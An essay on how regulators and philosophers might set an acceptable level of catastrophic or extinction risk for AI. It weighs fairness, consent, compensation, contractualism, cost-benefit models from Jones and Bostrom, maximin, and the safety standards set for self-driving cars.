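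Comparing totals has the important advantage of saving lives. Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, notes that such techniques can show how to reduce risk more with the same resources, although he finds their current forms inadequate. Hansson gives the example of a region where 300 people a year would die on the roads if seat belts were compulsory and 400 if they were optional. With so many accidents, the actual number of deaths should be close to the expected number, so a government that picks the option with fewer expected deaths can be confident that fewer people will die.

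He then considers a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending in the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him, even though refusing means about nine more deaths on average. In a similar example in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, the alternative is to give each of a hundred people a 1-in-100 chance of dying. The expected deaths are then 0.9 and 1, so it is much harder to justify exposing one person to a 90% risk, because doing so prevents only 0.1 deaths on average.

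### Consent

If the problem with B and C is that people run risks for someone else's benefit, an obvious solution is to ask their permission. Hansson, citing Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on imposing risks, stresses that people take risks, run them or impose them on others. It matters whether someone endangers his own life or another person's to make his fortune. Chauncey Starr tried to measure this difference by distinguishing between voluntary and involuntary activities.

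Robert Nozick, a philosopher who held that people have very strong rights against each other, asked how small a chance of killing someone must be for imposing it not to violate her rights. If any chance violates them, nobody may drive a car through a town where other people live. If only chances above some probability do, someone has to specify that probability. Nozick thought that a traditional theory of rights couldn't provide one, because it sets no minimum size for harms that are certain. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even though she will hardly miss it.

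The analogy is imperfect because a tiny chance of death differs from a tiny loss. But Hansson agrees that nothing in a theory of rights determines where to set the limit. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm examines this approach and another that lets people infringe the right if they pay compensation. He finds serious practical problems with both and thinks the right is untenable without an adequate account of the threshold.

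The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* calls it implausible to separate acceptable from unacceptable probabilities without considering the benefits. Someone who sets a risk threshold for AI by copying only the number from aviation or nuclear power leaves the benefits out in this way.

Requiring everyone's actual consent gives each person a veto. One nervous resident could stop A and cost a million people £100 each. Hansson points out that people could also veto each other's cars and coal fires until hardly anybody could do anything.

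Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions, for example if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. But people handle uncertainty differently. Someone who doesn't know who she will be in C has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being an owner and getting £100,000, which is worth £100 on average, the same as she would get in A. If she cares only about averages, she will be indifferent between A and C, but if she is cautious, she will insist on A. Hansson doesn't think anyone has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would reach an agreement, and if they all had the same attitude, that attitude would determine the choice rather than their consent.

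### Compensation

If the winners actually pay the losers, C becomes more like A. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) asks when they should pay, using a case from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who loses his left arm when a piece of an airliner falls on him. He is one of ten million people who live under flight paths and don't benefit from flying. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of an injury like his over a lifetime, so about ten will be hurt.

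Airlines could pay each victim $500,000, which Endörfer assumes would fully make up for the injury. Or they could pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more. Both schemes cost $5 million on average, and before the accident both are worth 50 cents to Jeb. But after the accident, it would be callous to tell him that the 50 cents he already received was his compensation.

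One objection is that people under flight paths dread an uncompensated injury and would therefore insist on the $500,000. Endörfer answers that most of us live with tiny risks of this kind without much fear, and that a slightly larger payment in advance would make up for any fear. Another objection is that bystanders would still have to help Jeb because he is badly hurt. But a trip to hospital alone would leave him far worse off than he needs to be, and help worth $500,000 would amount to the compensation he would have received under the first scheme.

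Compensation works best for damage to property and worst for deaths. Nozick defines full compensation as leaving the victim no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened, which no payment can do for someone who is dead. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* considers harms that people can repair but not fully compensate, and argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of more harm than anyone could realistically repair. This seems a sensible rule for disasters, but a version that covered every death would forbid driving unless it made an exception.

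### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own solution starts from a right not to be exposed to danger by others. The right is not absolute, so he asks what can override it and refines his answer in steps.

A benefit to somebody else isn't enough to justify putting a person at risk, because that would allow a factory to poison its neighbours. But requiring every activity to benefit each person it puts at risk is too strict. Under that rule, a woman could forbid a stranger to drive through her town because she gains nothing from his trip. Yet she may gain from an arrangement that lets them both drive, even though each endangers the other. The risks don't have to be of the same kind. She might live near a factory whose product she never buys, and use something made in a distant factory. If that factory's neighbours buy the product made near her, everyone can benefit from allowing both factories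 to operate.

This suggests that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that benefits her. But such a system could still be very unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class leads a protected life and the other does all the dangerous work. If the workers are slightly better off than they would be outside society, the system benefits them too. He therefore adds that the system must give each person a fair share of the benefits. In his final version, a risk is acceptable only if it comes from an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person who faces it.

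A passes easily. Whether B and C pass depends on what else happens in the society. If the 10,000 people at risk in B get electricity from a power station that endangers the other 990,000, the exchange might be fair. If the 1,000 owners in C also own everything else, the arrangement in C is unfair.

The principle explains why most people object to C but not to traffic. It is much harder to apply than a numerical limit. Hansson calls it preliminary and leaves open what counts as a fair share. A regulator can check the failure rate of a valve, but to apply this principle she would have to assess the whole society around the factory. There is also a danger that every company will claim its own risks are balanced by someone else's benefits.

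Other philosophers put more weight on equity, meaning how equally a society spreads its risks. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, treats risks such as those from liquefied natural gas plants as more ethically controversial than those from eating saturated fat, because people have less choice about them. If nobody has chosen a risk, it seems unfair for some people to bear much more of it than others. This is a good objection to B. But equal risk can't be the only goal. A government could equalize the risk in B by exposing the other 990,000 people to the same 1-in-10,000 risk, which would kill 99 more people a year and help nobody. Equality of risk also can't distinguish A from C, because the risk is spread equally in both. An advocate of equity therefore has to count benefits as well as risks, and then faces Hansson's question of what a fair share is.

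### What could each person reasonably object to?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a moral theory that addresses such questions by comparing individual complaints. An act is wrong if it violates any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so contractualists don't add up different people's complaints. If ten million people each have a slight discomfort, none of them has a complaint strong enough to justify killing one man to relieve them all.

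This seems well suited to protecting a minority from a majority that wants to make money at its expense. In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) thinks it may also explain why we can accept a risk of harms that nobody is allowed to impose on us directly. For example, a town may build a bridge even though a builder will probably die, but it may not kill a builder to get a bridge. Lenman finds it difficult to say exactly what "directly" means here.

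Contractualists disagree about when to compare the complaints. On the *ex ante* ("before the event") view, a person's complaint depends on her prospects when the decision is made, so a small chance of death gives her only a small complaint. On the *ex post* ("after the event") view, if it is almost certain that someone will die, that person's complaint has the full weight of a death, even though nobody yet knows who she is.

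Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view with an example that Rüger (2018) describes and criticizes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless a doctor vaccinates them. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die if the doctor uses it. The *ex post* view favours the first vaccine, because losing the use of a leg is not as bad as dying.

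Frick asks what the doctor should do for a single child. Rüger supposes that life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0. The risky vaccine is then worth 9.99 on average, so it is better for that child, and for every other child taken separately. The doctor can later tell each family, including those whose child died, that she did what was best for their child on the information she had.

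Rüger rejects this argument, though he finds it seductive. He imagines 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. A villain will either shoot at the weak box and kill the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25 and disfigure the hostages in them, reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that the 25 should suffer the smaller injury. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one, and the expected value of her life is slightly higher if the villain shoots at it (about 9.62 against 9.52). On the *ex ante* view, we should therefore let one hostage die. Rüger can't see why hiding who is in the weak box should make that right.

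The *ex post* view has the opposite problem, because it seems to forbid nearly everything. Somebody under the flight paths is almost certain to lose a limb, and no passenger would suffer as much from staying at home. Endörfer argues that compensation makes this view less restrictive, since full payment after the accident can remove the victim's complaint. He also thinks critics exaggerate how much the view forbids when compensation isn't feasible.

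Neither the *ex ante* nor the *ex post* version of contractualism separates A from C. Suppose we again value each person's risk at £2 million per death. The *ex ante* view allows A, where everyone gains £100 for a risk worth £2, and C, where each owner would lose £100,000 if the activity stopped. It forbids B, where the exposed people have a complaint worth £200 and the others would lose only £101 each if the activity stopped. A simple one-in-a-million limit on individual risk gives the same results. If there is no compensation and we can expect a death in each case, the *ex post* view counts against all three.

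The people in C might ask for a share of the money rather than an end to the activity. Kumar and Yunmeng Cai think that people at risk can reject an arrangement if a safer or better-compensated one would provide similar benefits to others. Endörfer's comparison assumes that compensation costs society little. In C, paying everyone £2 would cost each owner about £2,000. If contractualists compare complaints one at a time and measure them in money, each owner's £2,000 complaint is larger than any other person's £2 complaint, and the rule against adding up small complaints now protects the owners from the combined complaints of the other 999,000 people.

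A contractualist can avoid this by counting more than money and safety. Kumar also allows people to object to a type of conduct itself, apart from its consequences. Someone in C might reasonably object to others treating her life as a free input to their business, even if her risk is tiny. This is probably the best contractualist argument against C, but it doesn't determine how large a risk she must accept once the owners treat her fairly.

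### Is this already dealt with in practice?

Defenders of numerical limits can reply that a limit on individual risk prevents the worst unfairness, such as exposing someone to a 1-in-1,000 risk so that strangers can have cheaper petrol. They can add that if the limit is low enough, the remaining unfairness is trivial. On the figures above, compensation for a risk of one in a million a year would be about £2, which few people would bother to claim.

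This is a good reply for C, but it depends on the risk being very small. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the same calculation would value it at £2,000 per person. Someone who bore that risk and received nothing in return would have a serious complaint, even if everyone else were in the same position.

A second reply is that people who lose from one activity gain from another, as in Hansson's exchange between the neighbours of two factories. That may happen when each activity benefits a large part of the population, but it is less likely when each benefits only a few people. Suppose that a society has a hundred activities like C and chooses the 1,000 owners of each by lottery. A given person has only a 1-in-10 chance of ever being an owner, and it would take about 700 activities to give her an even chance. But the same people often own several companies, so her real chances would be worse.

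The government could also tax the owners. If it took a quarter of their £100 million and spent it equally on everyone, each person would get £25, which is more than twelve times what the risk is worth. Everyone would then come out ahead without any change to the safety rules, although each owner would still keep about £75,000. Leaving distribution to the tax system has some merit, because safety engineers have no special knowledge of fair taxation. But it works only if the government collects the tax and spends it on the people at risk. A regulator who approves C because the government could tax the owners later is relying on hypothetical compensation, as the Kaldor-Hicks test does.

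### Who gains from AI, and who can stay out of it?

Koessler and colleagues think the risks of frontier AI may stem largely from a small number of decisions by the companies that build it, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. They say a company necessarily accepts some level of risk when it makes these decisions. But most of the people who would die in an engineered pandemic have not accepted that risk themselves, since they don't work for the company, own its shares or use its products.

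Someone who is afraid of flying can take the train, but someone who refuses to use AI can still be harmed by a virus that another person made with its help, or by a blackout after a cyberattack. Her position is more like Jeb's than an airline passenger's. Moving abroad won't help her either, since a pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control could reach countries with no AI companies.

It is less clear whether the benefits will resemble those in A or C. If AI makes medicines cheaper everywhere, people who never use it may still gain a great deal. If it mainly replaces workers and raises profits, shareholders could gain while many of the people at risk also lose their income. A mixture seems more likely than either extreme, with users benefiting and people who can't afford the products gaining less or nothing. The probability of a catastrophe could be the same in all these cases.

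A limit on individual risk doesn't protect against unfairness when the risk is human extinction. The limit works in B because one group faces a much higher risk than everyone else. With extinction, everyone has the same chance of dying, so there is no such group. The case can be like A or like C, and applying the limit gives the same result either way. Smaller AI disasters can be more like B. For instance, an attack on one country's hospitals would kill patients there and leave AI users elsewhere unharmed.

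Several of the proposed solutions also work poorly for extinction risks. Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so it would have to be paid in advance. At a crude £2 million per life worldwide, compensating 8 billion people would cost £16 billion a year for a one-in-a-million yearly risk and £16 trillion for a yearly risk of 0.1%. Gains and losses also don't even out over many decisions. Hansson argues that minimizing expected deaths works well for car safety because accidents are frequent, but that in the case of nuclear war, no number of good decisions elsewhere can balance an event that kills most people.

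Oddly, the *ex post* view may be stricter about falling aircraft parts than about extinction, even when each person faces the same level of risk. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if each member of a population of *n* people has roughly a 1-in-*n* chance of suffering it. He equates this with near certainty that somebody will suffer it, although the probability is only about 63% if the risks are independent. A one-in-a-million risk easily passes this test for ten million people under flight paths, where at least one injury is more than 99.99% likely. But if everybody would die together, a one-in-a-million risk to each person means there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anybody dies. The *ex post* view may therefore have to discount the complaint about extinction heavily, and Endörfer notes that philosophers still debate how to discount in such cases.

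Getting consent from all 8 billion people is impossible. Governments can consent on behalf of their citizens in some sense, and Koessler and colleagues mention public consultation as a way to involve people in choosing a threshold. But a government that sets a risk threshold for its own AI companies is also deciding for foreigners, who can't vote it out and may get little of the tax revenue.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold involves a moral view. They think risk thresholds draw mostly on the principle of utility, because they concern outcomes and general welfare more than procedures and individual liberty. But they add that regulators can design thresholds to account for fairness and rights, and can also use other criteria, such as the consent of the people affected. A regulator could combine a limit on the probability of harm with a separate rule about who must benefit.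 This would distinguish A from C, but the regulator could not take the second rule from an aviation or nuclear limit.

### Too lax, too strict or uninformative?

A risk limit borrowed from another domain can be too strict or too lax, depending on how much the person exposed to the risk gains. If a death is valued at £2 million, someone who gains £100 a year comes out ahead as long as her yearly risk of death is below 1 in 20,000, so a limit of one in a million is fifty times too strict. If she gains nothing, no risk is worth running, and the same limit is too lax. If she gains £10,000 a year, the same calculation gives a limit of 1 in 200, but that is probably too high, because the payment people want for accepting a risk of death rises faster than the risk.

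Large benefits that everyone shares may not persuade people to accept a large risk either. About half of the Australians in the SARA survey turned down a package much like A, with far bigger benefits (including 20 more years of life) and a 1% risk of catastrophe.

The objection about benefits is strongest when someone uses a borrowed risk level to permit an AI system. If a company showed that its system was no more dangerous than flying, it would still have to explain how Jeb benefits. The objection is weaker when a system exceeds the limit, but the company can fairly ask whether AI does more for people than the activity the limit came from. To show that it does, the company would need to show benefits for the people its system puts at risk, not just a large worldwide total.

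The choice of limit also matters, because some limits already reflect the difference between people who benefit and people who don't. Britain tolerates ten times as much risk for workers, who get wages, as for the public. American launch rules also allow more collective risk to workers at neighbouring launch operations than to other bystanders. For someone who would never use AI, a limit for the neighbours of a chemical plant or the people under a rocket's path is a better starting point than one for airline passengers. The comparison is still rough, because the plant's neighbours may get jobs and lower local taxes from it, while a farmer on another continent may get neither from an AI company.

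## Would weighing the benefits directly give a better threshold?

A regulator could estimate AI's benefits and decide how much risk they justify. This is cost-benefit analysis, the main alternative to borrowing a limit from another domain. Koessler and colleagues found few regulators who had used it systematically to set an acceptable level of risk. They think it may be necessary for AI, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits.

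### Deaths per dollar at sea

The main exception they found is shipping. Skjong and Eknes's *Societal risk and societal benefits* (2002) outlined a way to set limits on societal risk for ships. The European Maritime Safety Agency later commissioned a review by DNV GL, *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (2015). According to a summary by Spouge, the review compared shipping's criteria with those of aviation, road transport and other industries.

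Maritime regulators work out how much economic value an activity must produce to outweigh one death. They take this ratio from aviation, which has good accident statistics and an excellent safety record, and they measure value by company revenue. Suppose airlines earn $500 billion a year and crashes kill 500 people a year (both figures are invented). That is one death per $1 billion of revenue, so a ferry that earns $20 million a year would be allowed 0.02 expected deaths a year, or one every 50 years.

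By the same ratio, an AI company with $100 billion in revenue would be allowed to cause 100 expected deaths a year. If extinction were the only danger, its yearly chance could be up to about 1 in 80 million, close to the upper end of Stuart Russell's proposed limit.

Koessler and colleagues object that revenue may not reflect many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. If a university used a language model to discover a malaria vaccine, the developer might earn a few thousand dollars in subscriptions while the vaccine saved thousands of children. Revenue can also overstate benefits. A company that doubled its prices and kept its customers would be allowed to cause twice as many deaths, even though its product did no more good than before.

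Revenue understates the benefits of flying too, since most passengers would pay more than the fare if they had to. This doesn't matter much when regulators compare aeroplanes with ferries, because the gap between price and benefit is probably similar for both and cancels out of the ratio. There is no reason to expect the same gap for AI.

The maritime method also borrows from another industry, because regulators who use it copy aviation's balance between risk and benefit instead of its level of risk. That balance is the number of deaths that occurred per dollar earned, and nobody set it by judging how many deaths a dollar of air travel is worth.

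### Three trade-offs

A full cost-benefit analysis would have to settle the three trade-offs that Koessler and colleagues identify. One is how to weigh harms against benefits. Larger benefits justify a looser threshold, but someone has to decide which benefits count and how to compare, for example, a scientific advance with the harm from disinformation. Regulators often say that no benefit can justify a risk above their upper limit. Koessler and colleagues take this to apply when regulators use the limit, and think regulators should always consider the benefits when setting it.

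A regulator also has to decide how much the cost of safety should count. She could set a looser threshold where safeguards are expensive, or follow the British approach, in which the upper limit is fixed and cost matters only for the ALARP duty below it.

The last trade-off is that a stricter threshold will block more safe systems, while a looser one will let more dangerous systems through. Suppose that blocking a safe system would cost £1 billion in lost benefits and approving a dangerous one would cost £1 trillion. The regulator should then block any system with more than about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous. If approving a dangerous system would cost only ten times as much as blocking a safe one, the regulator should tolerate a chance of up to 1 in 11.

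### The break-even rule

For a one-off risk that everyone dies, the comparison is simple. Let *d* be the probability of death, and give death a value of zero. Developing AI is then worthwhile if

(1 − *d*) × utility with AI > utility without AI

The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of utility without AI to utility with it, where utility measures how good people's lives are. If AI made life twice as good, people should accept any risk below 50%.

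It is hard to work out how much better life would be. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) starts from the value economists put on preventing a death in the United States, around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, this is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones uses this ratio to set the utility of present-day life at 6.

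He then considers how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic ("log") utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, however rich people already are. The formula is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. With bounded utility, there is a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. One of his bounded versions is 7 − 1/*c*, in which each doubling closes half of the remaining gap to 7. The break-even rule gives very different answers for the two:

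| Consumption rises to | Log utility | Highest acceptable risk | Bounded utility | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 6.69 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| 100 times | 10.61 | 43% | 6.99 | 14% |
| Infinity | infinite | anything short of 100% | 7 | 14% |

The choice of utility function hardly matters for a doubling of consumption, but for the enormous gains that some people expect from AI, it matters more than the size of the gain. Jones finds it unappealing that log utility would justify almost certain extinction for a chance at infinite consumption, and notes that much of the economics literature prefers bounded utility.

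### Jones's models of growth and extinction

In one of Jones's models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. People decide how many years to run it. Another year is worthwhile if the growth rate is greater than the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With a 1% risk and a year of life initially worth six times yearly consumption, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should start. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and at the same 1% risk they should stop when it reaches ten times their yearly consumption.

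With log utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches about one in three. With the bounded version above, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% of consumption, so people should never start. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration. With log utility, doubling the assumed yearly risk changes the right decision from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

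People with different incomes should also accept different levels of risk. With the bounded version, a year of life is worth six times their own yearly consumption for average Americans, 2.5 times for people who consume half as much, and 13 times for people who consume twice as much. The poorer person should therefore accept even the 2% yearly risk, and the richer one should refuse even the 1% risk.

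Jones's other model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
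|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (the bounded version above) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption justifies a 7.1% risk here, compared with 14% under the simple break-even rule, because people would have become richer without AI anyway.

Halving the death rate makes a much bigger difference to the acceptable risk than infinite wealth does. With a 1% death rate and a 1% discount rate, the whole future counts for as much as 50 years of life today, and cutting the death rate to 0.5% raises that to about 67 years. Since 50 is 25% less than 67, people should accept about a 25% risk even if they get no richer. In slides summarizing these results, Jones (2025) says that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters.

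Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree with that, and Jones acknowledges that treating extinction as worse could lead to more conservative cutoffs. Regulators draw F-N lines because they don't think individual risk is all that matters.

The cutoffs also apply only to a take-it-or-leave-it choice. If people can make AI safer, they may have good reason to do so even when the risk is already below the cutoff. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. Using his 4.9% cutoff as a safety standard without this spending is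 the same mistake as copying a British limit without ALARP.

### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) arrives at far higher acceptable risk levels by focusing on longer life. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

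In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, rather than never, increases life expectancy if

(1 − *d*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97%.

If the medical advance were much smaller and people gained only 20 years, the cutoff would fall to 33%. But about half of the Australians in the SARA survey turned down 20 extra years at a 1% risk, so maximizing life expectancy poorly describes what many people want.

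Bostrom recognizes that extra years may be worth less to people who already expect many. For example, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He adjusts for this using a figure from health economics, but applying that figure to the choice between 40 and 1,400 years lowers the cutoff only from 97% to about 93%.

People may also be able to wait for AI to become safer. If safety research reduces the risk at a rate *r*, Bostrom's formula implies that they should launch when the risk falls to

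(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40) and *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). Suppose the risk starts at 20% and researchers cut it by a fifth each year. The best time to launch is after about three years, at a risk of about 10%. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by only about two percentage points, while about 2.5% of the population would die in the meantime.

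The acceptable risk in this model depends on how fast safety research progresses. If researchers halved the risk every year, people should wait until it fell to about 3%. If they cut it by only 5% a year, launching at a 32% risk would be justified, because waiting would reduce the risk so slowly.

Bostrom's more detailed models include discounting, better quality of life and safety tests. In these models, the best strategy is often to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for months or a few years, when researchers can study the actual system. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development into secret or military programmes.

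Results about pauses can be fragile. Houlden (2024), in a post on *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases.

### The replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. At 58, he has fewer years left than most people, so on Bostrom's assumptions he should be more willing than they are to take the risk, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

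A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away almost all moral and practical problems. They expected people to cite it to support faster AI development despite its disclaimer about policy. Bostrom answered that he doesn't regard the interests of existing people as the whole of ethics. He thinks it is still worth working out what those interests imply, because they may be one part of a more plausible view.

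That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it means that nobody should use 97% as a risk threshold. By the same arithmetic, a treatment certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would be acceptable if the other three lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would refuse to impose such a treatment on everyone, and their reasons still apply when the deaths are uncertain.

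### Do future generations count?

In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the view that the aim is to minimize extinction risk. On that view, ordinary deaths matter much less because humanity survives them.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from AI with other threats to humanity's survival. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year. In the earlier example, where the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, people should by this rule wait about 17 years and launch at a risk of about 0.4%. If they count only existing people, they should wait three years and launch at 10%.

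If safety research cut the risk by only 5% a year, the acceptable risk would be about 2% even on this view. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Giving more weight to the future doesn't always make people more cautious. In Jones's model with bounded utility and infinite consumption, it lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, it raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too, and with an unchanged birth rate there would be more and more of them. Jones shows that even if the number of births each year stays constant, doubling lifespans would double the population, which would justify a risk of up to 50%.

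This depends on treating a larger population as better in itself. Someone who cares about future generations mainly because she wants humanity to continue would see little reason to risk extinction for a larger population.

### Who gets the gains?

Jones and Bostrom both mostly assume that everyone benefits. In Jones's models, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. Under the bounded formula, the break-even risk depends heavily on this assumption. It is 13% if AI makes everyone ten times richer. If average consumption rises just as much but the richest 1% get the entire increase, the break-even risk falls to about 0.17%, because average utility rises only from 6 to about 6.01.

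So a cost-benefit analysis can take some account of distribution if it counts an extra dollar as worth less to a rich person, instead of just adding up money. But even that analysis would permit a 0.17% chance of death for the other 99%, who get no benefit, which is the same unfairness as in the earlier example of the 1,000 owners.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so giving their interests extra weight favours moving faster. This argument works only if they receive the medicine and the money. He leaves aside whether the countries and companies that develop superintelligence would benefit more than others.

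### Avoiding the worst outcome

Some people would reject balancing benefits against extinction at all. One alternative is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If developing AI could end in extinction and not developing it could at worst leave life as it is, following this rule means not developing it, however large the benefits or small the risk.

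The economist John Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by such a rule. Someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago, because the plane there might crash.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also thinks maximin is usually a bad rule for regulators, since following it can lead them to sacrifice large benefits to avoid remote dangers. He finds it more reasonable when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, especially if avoiding the catastrophe doesn't require giving up very large benefits.

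Extinction would be catastrophic, and estimates of its probability differ so widely that they may not count as estimates. But the possible gains from AI are also very large. Maximin is therefore easier to defend as a reason to delay AI than as a reason to ban it permanently, because a delay only postpones those gains.

Maximin also needs a safe option. Bostrom points out that people who forgo superintelligence still face other threats to humanity's survival, some of which superintelligence might have prevented. If extinction is possible either way, the worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer either choice. A defender could ignore the less likely routes to extinction, but would then need to say how unlikely a route must be to be ignored. That would mean setting a risk threshold and using the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without.

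### What each method takes for granted

A regulator who borrows a risk limit from another industry assumes that the industry balanced risk and benefit correctly, and that the same balance suits AI. Weighing AI's benefits directly avoids both assumptions, but the regulator then has to estimate benefits that don't exist yet, put a value on life, and decide whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

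The assumptions behind Jones's 4.9% are at least visible, so anyone who thinks the figure is too high can change the value of a year of life or the discount rate and recalculate it. One in a million is much harder to dispute because there is no list of the benefits it was meant to allow for.

The two methods also give very different thresholds. A one-off risk of 4.9% equals the total risk that a limit of one in a million per year would allow over 49,000 years. Some of this gap comes from the size of the benefits that Jones assumes, and some arises because regulators usually limit risks that a company can reduce at a reasonable cost. Neither explanation shows that people would knowingly accept a 4.9% chance of extinction.

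Direct weighing is also easier for a company to exploit. In Jones's model, a developer who convinces the regulator that its AI will halve the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, and nobody can check the claim until the AI exists. A fixed limit doesn't change when a company promises more, but it would also block an AI that really could double everyone's lifespan.

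## What happened when self-driving cars needed a safety level?

Self-driving cars are probably the clearest case in which regulators have judged an AI system against a risk people already run. Human drivers kill and injure people on the same roads every day, so the risk they pose was an obvious benchmark. Several regulators used it, but they chose different kinds of human driver for the comparison and mostly avoided giving a number.

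### Safer than which driver?

In 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, considered three safety standards for self-driving cars: safer overall than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), everyone who answered the commissions' consultation wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

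The choice between an average and a careful driver as the benchmark matters because bad drivers raise the average crash rate. Suppose careful drivers cover 80% of all miles at half the average crash rate, while tired, drunk and distracted drivers cover the other 20% at three times the average. A self-driving car that is 10% safer than average would then crash 80% more often than a careful driver. Pedestrians would be slightly safer if it replaced a random car, but a careful driver who switched to it would be more likely to crash.

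Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) compared the cars with human drivers in general. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, its main finding was that automated driving is an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risk. This goes further than permitting safer cars, since it implies that keeping them off the road is wrong. But "fewer accidents" doesn't specify how many fewer, or whether a fatal crash counts for more than a dented bumper.

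In Britain, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without the cars. The act allows a stricter standard, but the Department for Transport's June 2026 draft asked only for equivalent safety. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that requiring one would go beyond international rules and delay the safety benefits. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* envisages the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027, so the draft is still some way from being put into practice.

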